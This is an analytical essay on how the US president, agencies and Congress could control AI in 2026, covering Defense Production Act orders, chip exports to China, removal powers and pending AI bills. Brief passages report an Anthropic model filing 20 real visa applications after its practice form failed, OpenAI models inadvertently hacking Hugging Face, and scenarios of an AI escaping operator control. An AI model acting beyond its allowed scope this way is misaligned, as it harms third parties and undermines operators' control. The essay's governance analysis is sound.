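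Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president, in a declared emergency, close or take over devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. That definition might cover most computers and data centres. No president has tried to use the law this way, and a judge seems very unlikely to accept that reading.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's electricity quickly, even if an AI system had escaped its operator's control. If the company wouldn't stop voluntarily, officials' realistic option would be to go to court. Cutting grid power also might not shut a data centre down immediately. In two recent cases, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

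A president has the firmest legal basis for a halt when the companies consent to it. Under section 708 of the DPA, a president can approve a voluntary agreement among competitors and give them a defence against antitrust suits. LawAI suggests that AI companies could use one to pause training together. This could help if every company wanted to stop but was afraid of being the only one, though it wouldn't stop a company that wanted to continue.

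### "Give the military this model"

If the president wants the military to have a model that the company already sells, a priority order on the usual terms has a strong legal basis, because section 101 expressly covers it and agencies routinely issue such orders. The government's case gets weaker as the demand moves away from what the company normally offers. The government could arguably require the company to remove its limits on use. An order for a model that the company has built but never released is harder to justify, since the company can say it doesn't supply it, and an order to retrain a model is the hardest to justify.

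Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), an order to supply a model has a firmer legal footing than an order to stop a training run. Congress wrote the DPA to get goods and services to the military, and supplying a model fits that purpose. To stop a run, government lawyers would have to argue that the power to compel work includes the power to prevent it. If advisers warned that an unfinished model could disable a power grid, the president would have a weak legal basis for stopping the work, but a fairly strong one for putting the model to military use once it was on sale.

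### Emergency power or new legislation

People who want presidents to have broad emergency powers argue mainly that presidents can act faster than Congress. A major AI law could take years, whereas the Commerce Department took a day to bind Nvidia by letter. They also argue that legislators can't foresee every danger, so a narrow statute might leave out the one that matters. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the federal government should treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to private business decisions.

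Critics argue that presidents use flexible powers for purposes other than the intended ones. Grabow writes in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that administrations of both parties have kept expanding the idea of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), Heath criticises the June 2026 testing order for relying on broad discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking. After Hegseth's threat, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the DPA against American companies would destroy bipartisan support for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Rozenshtein thinks the dispute would never have arisen if Congress had set rules for military AI.

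The case for new legislation is stronger for halting a training run, partly because of speed. A president who has to rely on a broad reading of the DPA may lose weeks to a lawsuit, while a statute passed in advance could let a named official act within hours. The statute could also define what counts as a danger and when the order expires. In July 2026, after OpenAI models inadvertently hacked the AI startup Hugging Face, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a bill of roughly this type. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Even an official with clear authority would have to find the right machines and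 deal with their backup power.

Most of the DPA will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. Congress had already extended the deadline from September 30 in a stopgap spending law. A longer renewal is pending in the House, where a committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Under that rule, Hegseth would have needed a declared emergency before he could compel Anthropic to do anything, but Trump could have declared one himself the same day.

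## How advisers and agencies shape a president's AI decisions

Although a president has the legal power to issue an order, officials usually draft it, decide which versions the president sees, and carry out the one the president signs. This lets them influence what the president chooses and what happens afterwards, though they usually can't veto anything.

### Where a president's options come from

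The political scientist Graham Allison studied the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), he objected to treating a government as one person who weighs the options and picks the best, and he proposed two alternatives.

In Graham Allison's organisational model, a government is a collection of agencies with their own routines, equipment and plans. A president mostly picks from what the agencies already know how to do. During the Cuban missile crisis, some of John F. Kennedy's advisers wanted a small air strike on only the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The air force had planned a much larger attack, and its commanders wouldn't promise that even this would destroy every missile. That made a naval blockade look better, and Kennedy chose it.

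The bureaucratic model explains decisions as the result of bargaining among the people who run the agencies. They want different things because they have different jobs and different information, and the result may be a compromise that none of them proposed. On AI, an official who promotes exports would probably worry about lost chip sales, and an intelligence official about what Chinese laboratories do with the chips.

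Stephen Krasner objected to the bureaucratic model of policymaking in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) because presidents choose their advisers and decide whom to listen to. If the advisers all favor the same policy, the president may have picked them for that reason. Krasner also thought the model gave presidents an excuse for their own decisions.

In *The Insiders' Game* (2024), a book about democracies' decisions on war, Elizabeth Saunders examines how insiders can hurt a leader who overrules them. These insiders are legislators, military commanders and senior civilian officials. They can withhold something the leader needs, such as votes or willing cooperation, or say publicly that the leader is making a mistake. Public criticism matters because most voters pay little attention to foreign policy until insiders start fighting about it. Leaders therefore make concessions to win support,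 or withhold information from likely critics. In Saunders's account, Lyndon Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam partly because he feared that hawkish insiders would retaliate if he didn't.

Neither theory gives private companies much of a role. AI companies build the product and have much of the expertise, so their executives can influence a president as much as a cabinet member can.

### The testing order

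The draft executive order that Trump refused to sign on May 21, 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review a model before release and formal authority to evaluate frontier models, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. It also contained reporting requirements similar to Biden's. The order Trump signed on June 2 asks companies to provide access voluntarily, for up to 30 days.

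The Next Web describes the 90-day review as mandatory. That may be too strong, since other accounts described early access under the draft as an invitation. A mandatory review would also have needed statutory authority, perhaps from the Defense Production Act.

The Next Web credits the change to a pro-industry faction in the White House, without naming anyone on either side, and calls Silicon Valley's objections decisive. AI companies argued that compulsory testing would slow them down, set a precedent for government control over releases and put them at a disadvantage against Chinese firms that faced no such requirement. China's internet regulator already assesses public chatbots before release, which weakens the last argument. But Trump gave a very similar reason for cancelling the ceremony. The companies may have persuaded him, or he may already have believed it.

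The officials who wanted a stronger order did get a clearinghouse through which the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies would find security flaws in software and coordinate repairs. The Next Web describes part of the order as a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with a striking ability to find such flaws.

It also put the NSA, an intelligence agency, in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the NSA's director decides this using classified tests of a model's hacking ability, after consulting three other officials. A company can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. That release may come well before the public launch.

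Allison's organisational model fits this arrangement well. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and the tests measure hacking. A model that could help someone design a virus might not count as a covered frontier model if it were mediocre at breaking into computers. The NSA also works in secret. Ropes & Gray points out that a company may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, and that outsiders won't be able to comment as they could on an ordinary federal standard.

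Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so an agency can't cite the section as authority to require a licence. But Trump could still issue a different order, and an agency could rely on a statute instead. The clause also didn't stop the administration from asking OpenAI later the same month to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

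### Selling the H200 to China

Trump's chip policy had already changed direction twice before the H200 decision. Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to meet export limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended those sales, arguing that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival.

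Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted to sell China more advanced chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials had persuaded Trump not to discuss sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest line, with Xi. A month later Trump approved sales to China of the H200, which came out in 2023 and is a generation behind Blackwell. The approval followed intense lobbying by Huang, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). Huang has called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Opponents of the sales wanted to preserve the American lead by denying Chinese laboratories computing power.

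The chip deal looks like a bargain the bureaucratic model would predict. The hawks kept Blackwell out of China, Nvidia's Jensen Huang got to sell the company's second-best chip there, and the government got 25% of the revenue. But the deal is just as consistent with a president who found the 25% share appealing, and public reporting doesn't settle which explanation is better.

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government needed another way to collect the payment. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips travelled to China through the United States, which let the government collect its share as a 25% tariff.

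Under a 1995 executive order, the Commerce Department is supposed to circulate export licence applications to the State, Defense and Energy departments. If the departments disagree, a Commerce official makes the first decision, and a department that objects can appeal to an interagency committee, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president. An objecting department can therefore delay a licence and force more senior officials to take responsibility for it, but it can't block the licence by itself, and the president can change the procedure.

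Other departments' objections seem to have had little effect on approvals of Nvidia H200 sales to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau that issues export licences, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Two people told the publication that he sometimes ordered approvals over those objections. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records released by a House committee of the licences the bureau granted to Nvidia and its competitor AMD between December 2025 and May 2026.

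Those records carried the note "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The American officials who opposed the sales had failed to prevent their approval, but the Chinese government blocked most of them because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. It allowed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each company could buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

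American policy tightened in November 2026, after Huang resigned over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting advanced American chips to Chinese customers from data centres in other countries. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their users. Exporters also need licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, identifies the measure as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency addresses public comments.

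In a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal called the rule "long-awaited" and saw it as a sign of the Huang affair's influence. If that's right, the scandal helped officials who already wanted stricter controls. Allison's bureaucratic model allows for this, since an option can sit in an agency for months until an outside event weakens its opponents.

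Nvidia announced a day later that it had stopped selling the H200 and related chips to China. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the latest quarter. On November 23, Nvidia reinstated Huang under pressure from Trump. Reuters' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026) reported that this worried some US officials and angered lawmakers in both parties, some of whom want tighter controls. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review chip sales to China. As of early December 2026, the previous year's H200 policy and the stricter rule on data centres both remain in place, and both are still disputed.

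### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced an AI task force on October 4, 2026, called the Super Intelligence Force after his preferred name for the technology. It is supposed to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States in the lead. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a harder task, reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs Trump's AI task force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks are also members (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, even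 though it licenses chip exports and has the AI testing centre. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

The Super Intelligence Force's main task is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should do about them. The group adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day clock, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, the group commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models. It didn't discuss new laws or rules.

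The task force's first case involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise filling in a government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over the summer (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government. The task force responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately, and it put Michael in charge of designing a reporting system.

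The day after the October meeting, the NSA and two other agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", defined as incidents in which an AI agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near-misses, and asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and investigate causes before restarting a system. A company that followed the guidance would give officials much better information than they have now, but it would also provide evidence to anyone who wanted to sue it, which Hoefer thinks could discourage candour.

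On December 3, the task force's leaders and AI companies set deadlines for four goals from a nonbinding accord the companies had signed in September. The companies have until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The task force has so far set procedures and deadlines and demanded disclosure, but companies face no legal penalty for ignoring them. Its leaders have warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". Companies that remember the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in February may take that warning somewhat seriously.

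### How officials slow or reshape an order

Officials who dislike an order can delay or weaken it without refusing it, by drafting slowly, asking for another legal review, reading a vague term narrowly or designing a test that catches very little. An order like the one on AI testing offers many such chances because it left agencies to work out the threshold, the tests and the terms of access.

Deliberate delay is hard to tell from ordinary slowness. For example, the White House was slow to publish its finished testing framework, possibly because somebody was obstructing it or because the agencies were arguing over how much of a partly classified system they could publish.

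Officials can also take a dispute outside the executive branch. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information about Kessler's pressure on his staff, and the report appeared while Congress was already moving to tighten chip controls. Under Saunders's theory, this publicity would be one of the drawbacks of overruling insiders. The report came too late to stop the licences Kessler had already approved, but an official who expects press coverage of the next override might hesitate.

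Officials who take these risks can lose their jobs. The president can dismiss the director of national intelligence, a cabinet secretary or the head of an export bureau at any time and for any reason. Career staff have separate civil service protections. Members of many independent agencies, which Congress set up to be less subject to White House control, also had protections until recently.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

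In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the FTC, without giving a cause. The law that created the agency lets a president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Slaughter sued, and the ABA Journal reports that a federal judge reinstated her and an appeals court agreed. The Journal describes the dismissals as part of a broader campaign to replace the leaders of independent agencies with loyalists.

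The Supreme Court ruled for Trump, six to three, on June 29, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court held the limits on removing FTC commissioners unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and gave the Federal Reserve as an example. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that, in a separate decision the same day, the Court did not let Trump fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor.

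The ruling changes little for most of the officials in the three AI cases, since Trump could already fire Kessler, Clayton and Michael. But Trump can now dismiss Ferguson without giving a reason. Ferguson runs an agency that Congress meant to be independent, and he also helps lead a White House task force.

The larger effect may be on laws that Congress hasn't written yet. People who want an independent AI regulator often picture something like the old FTC, whose members a president couldn't fire for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably fire the members of such a commission at will. To prevent that, Congress would have to persuade the Court that the AI regulator resembles the Federal Reserve, which looks difficult if the regulator can order a company to stop a training run.

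The power to dismiss officials matters even if presidents seldom use it, as a simple calculation shows. In the earlier example, three officials each approved a harmful act with probability 0.3 and a good one with probability 0.8, so requiring all three to approve let through 2.7% of harmful acts and 51.2% of good ones. If the president replaces each official who refuses, but only once per post, with someone of equally good judgement, the probability of getting approval for a harmful act from the official or their replacement is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The probability of getting all three approvals is then 0.51³, or about 13%. For a good act, it is (1 − 0.2²)³, or about 88%.

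With these numbers, one round of replacements makes harmful acts almost five times as likely, but it also allows most of the good acts that the first three officials would have blocked. The result is still better than leaving the decision to one person, who would approve more harmful acts and fewer good ones. But the calculation makes dismissal look better than it is, because a president who has just fired someone for saying no will look for a replacement who says yes. If the replacements always approve, every act passes. The officials who keep their jobs may also start saying yes to avoid being fired.

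### The case for presidential control

Supporters of the ruling think this is how the system should work. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, stresses that the Constitution gives any president the power of removal, whatever their party. Voters choose a president and can punish that president's party at the next election, but they can't vote out an export official who delays a licence or an NSA analyst who sets a threshold too high. If officials can quietly defeat a policy, voters may blame a president for a result the president tried to prevent.

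The argument for letting presidents dismiss officials is strongest when those officials would block something useful. A president who wanted strict testing of frontier AI might face resistance from Commerce Department officials who care about exports and Pentagon officials who want the newest models as soon as possible. Protecting those officials from dismissal would also protect their resistance to safety rules. Trump also favors speed. According to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, he welcomed the ruling as "greatly increasing Presidential Power at a time when it is most needed!"

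Slaughter's side can also appeal to democracy, because an elected Congress passed the FTC's removal limits and an elected president signed them. A president who thinks such a law is a mistake can ask Congress to repeal it. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Slaughter told NPR before the ruling that it was vital for the Court to preserve the agency's independence.

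Both sides could agree that a president should decide whether to license a chip or stage a model's release, and still disagree about who should control the information behind the decision. When a president fires an official for refusing to carry out a lawful order, voters get the policy they chose. But firing an official for reporting that a model failed its safety test leaves the president less informed and makes the next official less willing to report a failure. A president who can dismiss officials without giving a reason doesn't have to reveal whether an official was fired for refusing an order or for reporting a failure.

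## What Congress can block, require or fund

Congress can pass laws, withhold money and, through the Senate, reject nominees. Its committees can also call officials to testify, for example if a president fires one for reporting a failed safety test. Congress's most ambitious attempt to control a presidential decision about AI began in response to Trump's approval of H200 chip sales to China.

### The AI Overwatch Act

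Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes the version the committee took up a month later. For chips like Nvidia's H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a licence to export them to China, Russia or another listed country. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. For more powerful chips, such as the Blackwell line, Commerce would have to refuse every licence, and the president couldn't waive the ban.

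Nvidia had previously redesigned chips to fall just under an export limit, and the bill tried to prevent a repeat. The ban would have covered any chip that first went on sale after January 1, 2026 and had roughly the H200's processing power. The bill would also have cancelled existing licences and frozen new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China. Commerce couldn't have changed the thresholds for two years after that, which would have taken up most of Trump's remaining term.

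The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on January 21, 2026. The two opponents, Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, didn't explain their votes at the meeting. A third Republican, Darrell Issa, voted present and warned that "Congress is not a good regulator." He wanted the review at the start of a licence application so that it wouldn't delay chip production. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already objected. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that he shared a post claiming the bill would limit Trump's freedom to act on export controls, and commented, "Correct."

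As Sacks said, the bill would restrict the president, which was its purpose. Some opponents also argued that it would violate the president's constitutional authority over foreign affairs. Khawam finds this unconvincing, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce and presidents control exports under laws that Congress passed. Congress has also tightened such controls before. In a defence law for 1999, it moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's, out of concern about technology reaching China.

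### Why blocking a sale takes two thirds of Congress

A joint resolution, like a bill, goes to the president for signature, so a president who has approved a chip sale can veto a resolution to block it. Congress used to have an easier method. From the 1930s onwards, it often gave the executive branch a power but let one or both houses cancel a particular use of it without involving the president.

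The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, to remain in the United States, and the House had voted to reverse their decision. The Court ruled that a vote changing someone's legal rights is legislation, so it must pass both houses and go to the president. Before *Chadha*, Congress could block arms sales by a vote of both houses, without sending the measure to the president. It later rewrote the arms sales law to require a joint resolution.

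If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. Either 146 representatives or 34 senators (about 6% of all members of Congress) can therefore save the sale by voting with the president.

The Blackwell ban would be much harder for a president to escape than the H200 review. Congress would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house only once, to enact the ban, and the president could not then lift it without Congress's agreement. Under the review, Congress would need the signature or the two-thirds votes again for every sale it wanted to stop, so a president could sign the Act and then veto every resolution passed under it.

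Trump did something similar with arms sales in May 2019, when his administration declared an emergency to skip congressional review of 22 sales, worth about $8 billion, to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Both houses passed three resolutions against the sales, and Trump vetoed all three in July. The Senate tried to override the vetoes but never got more than 46 votes. The dispute took more than two months, over twice as long as the review period for an H200 licence under the Overwatch Act. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, by Khawam's count, and none has blocked a sale.

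The arms-sales review has had more influence through an informal practice, in which the State Department tells committee staff about a planned sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. If a committee's chair or its senior opposition member objects, the department generally waits and negotiates. Officials accept the delay to avoid a public fight or a stricter law, but no law requires them to wait. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite such an objection, and the committee's only recourse was another joint resolution.

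Khawam doubts that the same habit would develop for chips, because the administration opposes the policy behind the bill. Even so, formal notice under the Act would give committees time to question the official responsible before a licence took effect. Congress learned how many H200s the Commerce Department had approved for China only after the department had issued the licences.

### The annual defence bill

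The Overwatch Act's best route into law has been the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Lawfare reported that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had gone through this bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members attach measures that might never get a vote on their own. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes water projects and a forestry act alongside the chip measures. Anyone who wants to defeat the chip measures has to vote against the whole bill.

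The White House has its best chance to remove a measure while congressional leaders negotiate the final text. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. According to Khawam, it was left out of the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. But MeriTalk reported that the negotiators also left out a measure Trump had supported, the preemption of state AI laws.

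The 2026 defence bill met opposition mainly over the war in Iran, and little of it concerned chips. In July the House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212, and Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version. Trump was also threatening to sign nothing else until Congress sent him a voter-identification bill (Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Meanwhile, lawmakers added the Overwatch Act and two other chip measures to the defence legislation, over Beijing's objections (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

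Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the three chip measures on December 3. His was the last approval they needed to enter the final bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One committee chairman could therefore have stopped a proposal that 42 members of another committee had supported. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the measures had gained momentum from the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

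The negotiated text came out on December 8, and the House could vote on it within days. It would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling, and press American allies to sell less chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would also ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months. The January version of the Overwatch Act had a two-year ban, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*. McGuire said the new text would also require Commerce to license remote access to AI chips, so that Chinese companies couldn't rent the chips they aren't allowed to buy. H200 sales would remain possible case by case, Faisal reports.

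The Blackwell ban would largely write Trump's existing policy into law. Senator Jim Banks, the Republican who sponsored the measure in the Senate, presented it in July as support for that policy (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). This makes the ban easier for Trump to sign, but the ban would still reduce his discretion. Just before Trump met Xi in October 2025, Marco Rubio and other officials had to talk him out of discussing Blackwell sales with Xi. With the ban in force, Trump couldn't offer Xi those chips unless Congress changed the law.

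A president can veto the whole defence bill, but Congress can override the veto. Trump vetoed the bill for 2021, and Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. The narrow House vote in July 2026 suggests that this year's bill might not get such large majorities, though the negotiated text may attract more Democrats. A president can also sign the bill and then weaken a provision by writing the necessary rules slowly or defining its terms narrowly. A provision on remote access to chips looks particularly vulnerable to this, because it would depend on a Commerce Department licensing rule.

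### Bills on frontier AI

Congress has moved more slowly on the companies that train frontier AI than on the chips they use. In June 2026 Republican representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic representative Lori Trahan published a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, how they protect unreleased model weights and how they respond to serious safety incidents.

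Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. Companies would also have to cover dangers from models they use only internally, including the danger of a model evading human oversight. Fines for violations could reach $1 million a day. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a year of maximum fines would equal almost three quarters of its revenue, but a company as large as Google could easily afford them.

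A separate Senate draft would go further by letting the government block the release of models it judges unsafe. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has been negotiating it with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would be legally required to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. As of September, the negotiators hadn't published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

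The model in the opening example, which might be able to disable a power grid, is still in training. If the Senate negotiators keep their bill limited to blocking releases, it wouldn't let the government stop the training run or prevent the company from using the finished model internally. The separate House bill giving the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power might apply earlier, depending on whether its definition of a dangerous system covers a model still in training.

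Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal propose a testing programme at the Energy Department to look for risks including loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued. Trahan would rather put AI safety work in the Commerce Department, where she thinks the public could see it, than in the national security agencies. That would be a change from Trump's testing order, which had the National Security Agency decide which models to cover.

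None of these bills had the votes to move forward by mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump had called the risks of AI a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also argued that the government already had enormous regulatory power over AI companies. It is doubtful that this power extends to halting a training run, since no statute expressly lets the president do so.

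House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to, and warned that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could later turn into law. By contrast, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted independent testing and opposed replacing state laws with a weak federal standard.

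The party leaders and committee chairs who control the agenda can kill a bill without a vote. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation that he had scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, didn't expect any AI proposal to get a vote in September. In Tsebelis's terms, these legislators are nearly veto players, although the Constitution doesn't mention them.

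### Money

Spending is the one area where Congress can often stop a president by doing nothing. The executive branch can't spend money that Congress hasn't approved, and either house can refuse to approve it. A president who wanted to buy an AI company's models or build a government training centre would probably need a new appropriation. If either house didn't pass one, the president would have no bill to veto.

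This gives Congress much less influence over private AI development. Companies pay for their own training runs, and approving an export licence costs the government almost nothing. Trump's chip sales even bring in revenue. Congress could still forbid the use of any government money, including officials' salaries, to approve a particular kind of licence. The president would have to sign the spending bill containing that condition, but vetoing it might shut down part of the government.

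Presidents have found ways to spend more on a project than Congress approved, and to withhold money it did approve. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency and used military construction money for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. In 2025 his administration withheld about $4 billion in foreign aid by asking Congress to cancel it so late in the financial year that the money expired. A president could withhold money from an AI testing centre in the same way, so that it still formally existed but had few staff.

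Congress can also weaken its own instructions by not funding them. The defence law it passed in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on artificial general intelligence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* welcomed the committee as a way for senior defence leaders to follow progress in the United States and rival countries. LawAI was less impressed, since the committee has to meet only once every three months and Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget. Its report is due by January 31, 2027, so it might meet just three or four times before then.

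An expiry date gives Congress influence over a power it has already delegated. For example, a president who wants to keep using most of the Defense Production Act needs Congress to renew it. Legislators can ask for new limits in return, as the House committee did when it voted to confine priority orders to declared emergencies. If the law were permanent, Congress would need the president's signature or two thirds of each house to impose the same limit.

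### Nominees and witnesses

The Senate has to approve cabinet secretaries and many officials below them, including the head of the Commerce bureau that licenses chip exports. A majority can reject a nominee or demand a promise before confirming them, such as to consult Congress before approving sales of a new chip. But if the official breaks the promise, senators can remove them only by convicting them in an impeachment trial.

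A president can often do without a Senate-confirmed official. Federal law generally lets an acting official fill a vacant post for 210 days, and longer while a nomination is pending, which is ample time to approve licences. White House advisers such as David Sacks, who helped shape chip policy, don't need Senate confirmation.

Hearings and subpoenas can't cancel a president's decision, but they can make it more politically damaging by revealing how the president reached it. Committees can demand documents and testimony from officials and companies. Executive officials can resist by claiming that the president's communications are confidential, a claim companies can't normally make. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute officials for contempt of Congress. A committee investigating chip exports may therefore learn more from Nvidia than from the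 Commerce Department. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified publicly in early December 2026 and was due to appear before the House Intelligence Committee behind closed doors on December 10.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won control of both houses in the November 2026 midterms. When the new Congress meets in January, they will chair every committee and decide which bills get a vote. They will also control most subpoenas, so officials who approved H200 licences or asked OpenAI to stagger a release can expect more hostile questions. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts tougher oversight and possibly a federal AI standard. If Senate Democrats stay united, they will be able to reject Trump's nominees without any Republican votes.

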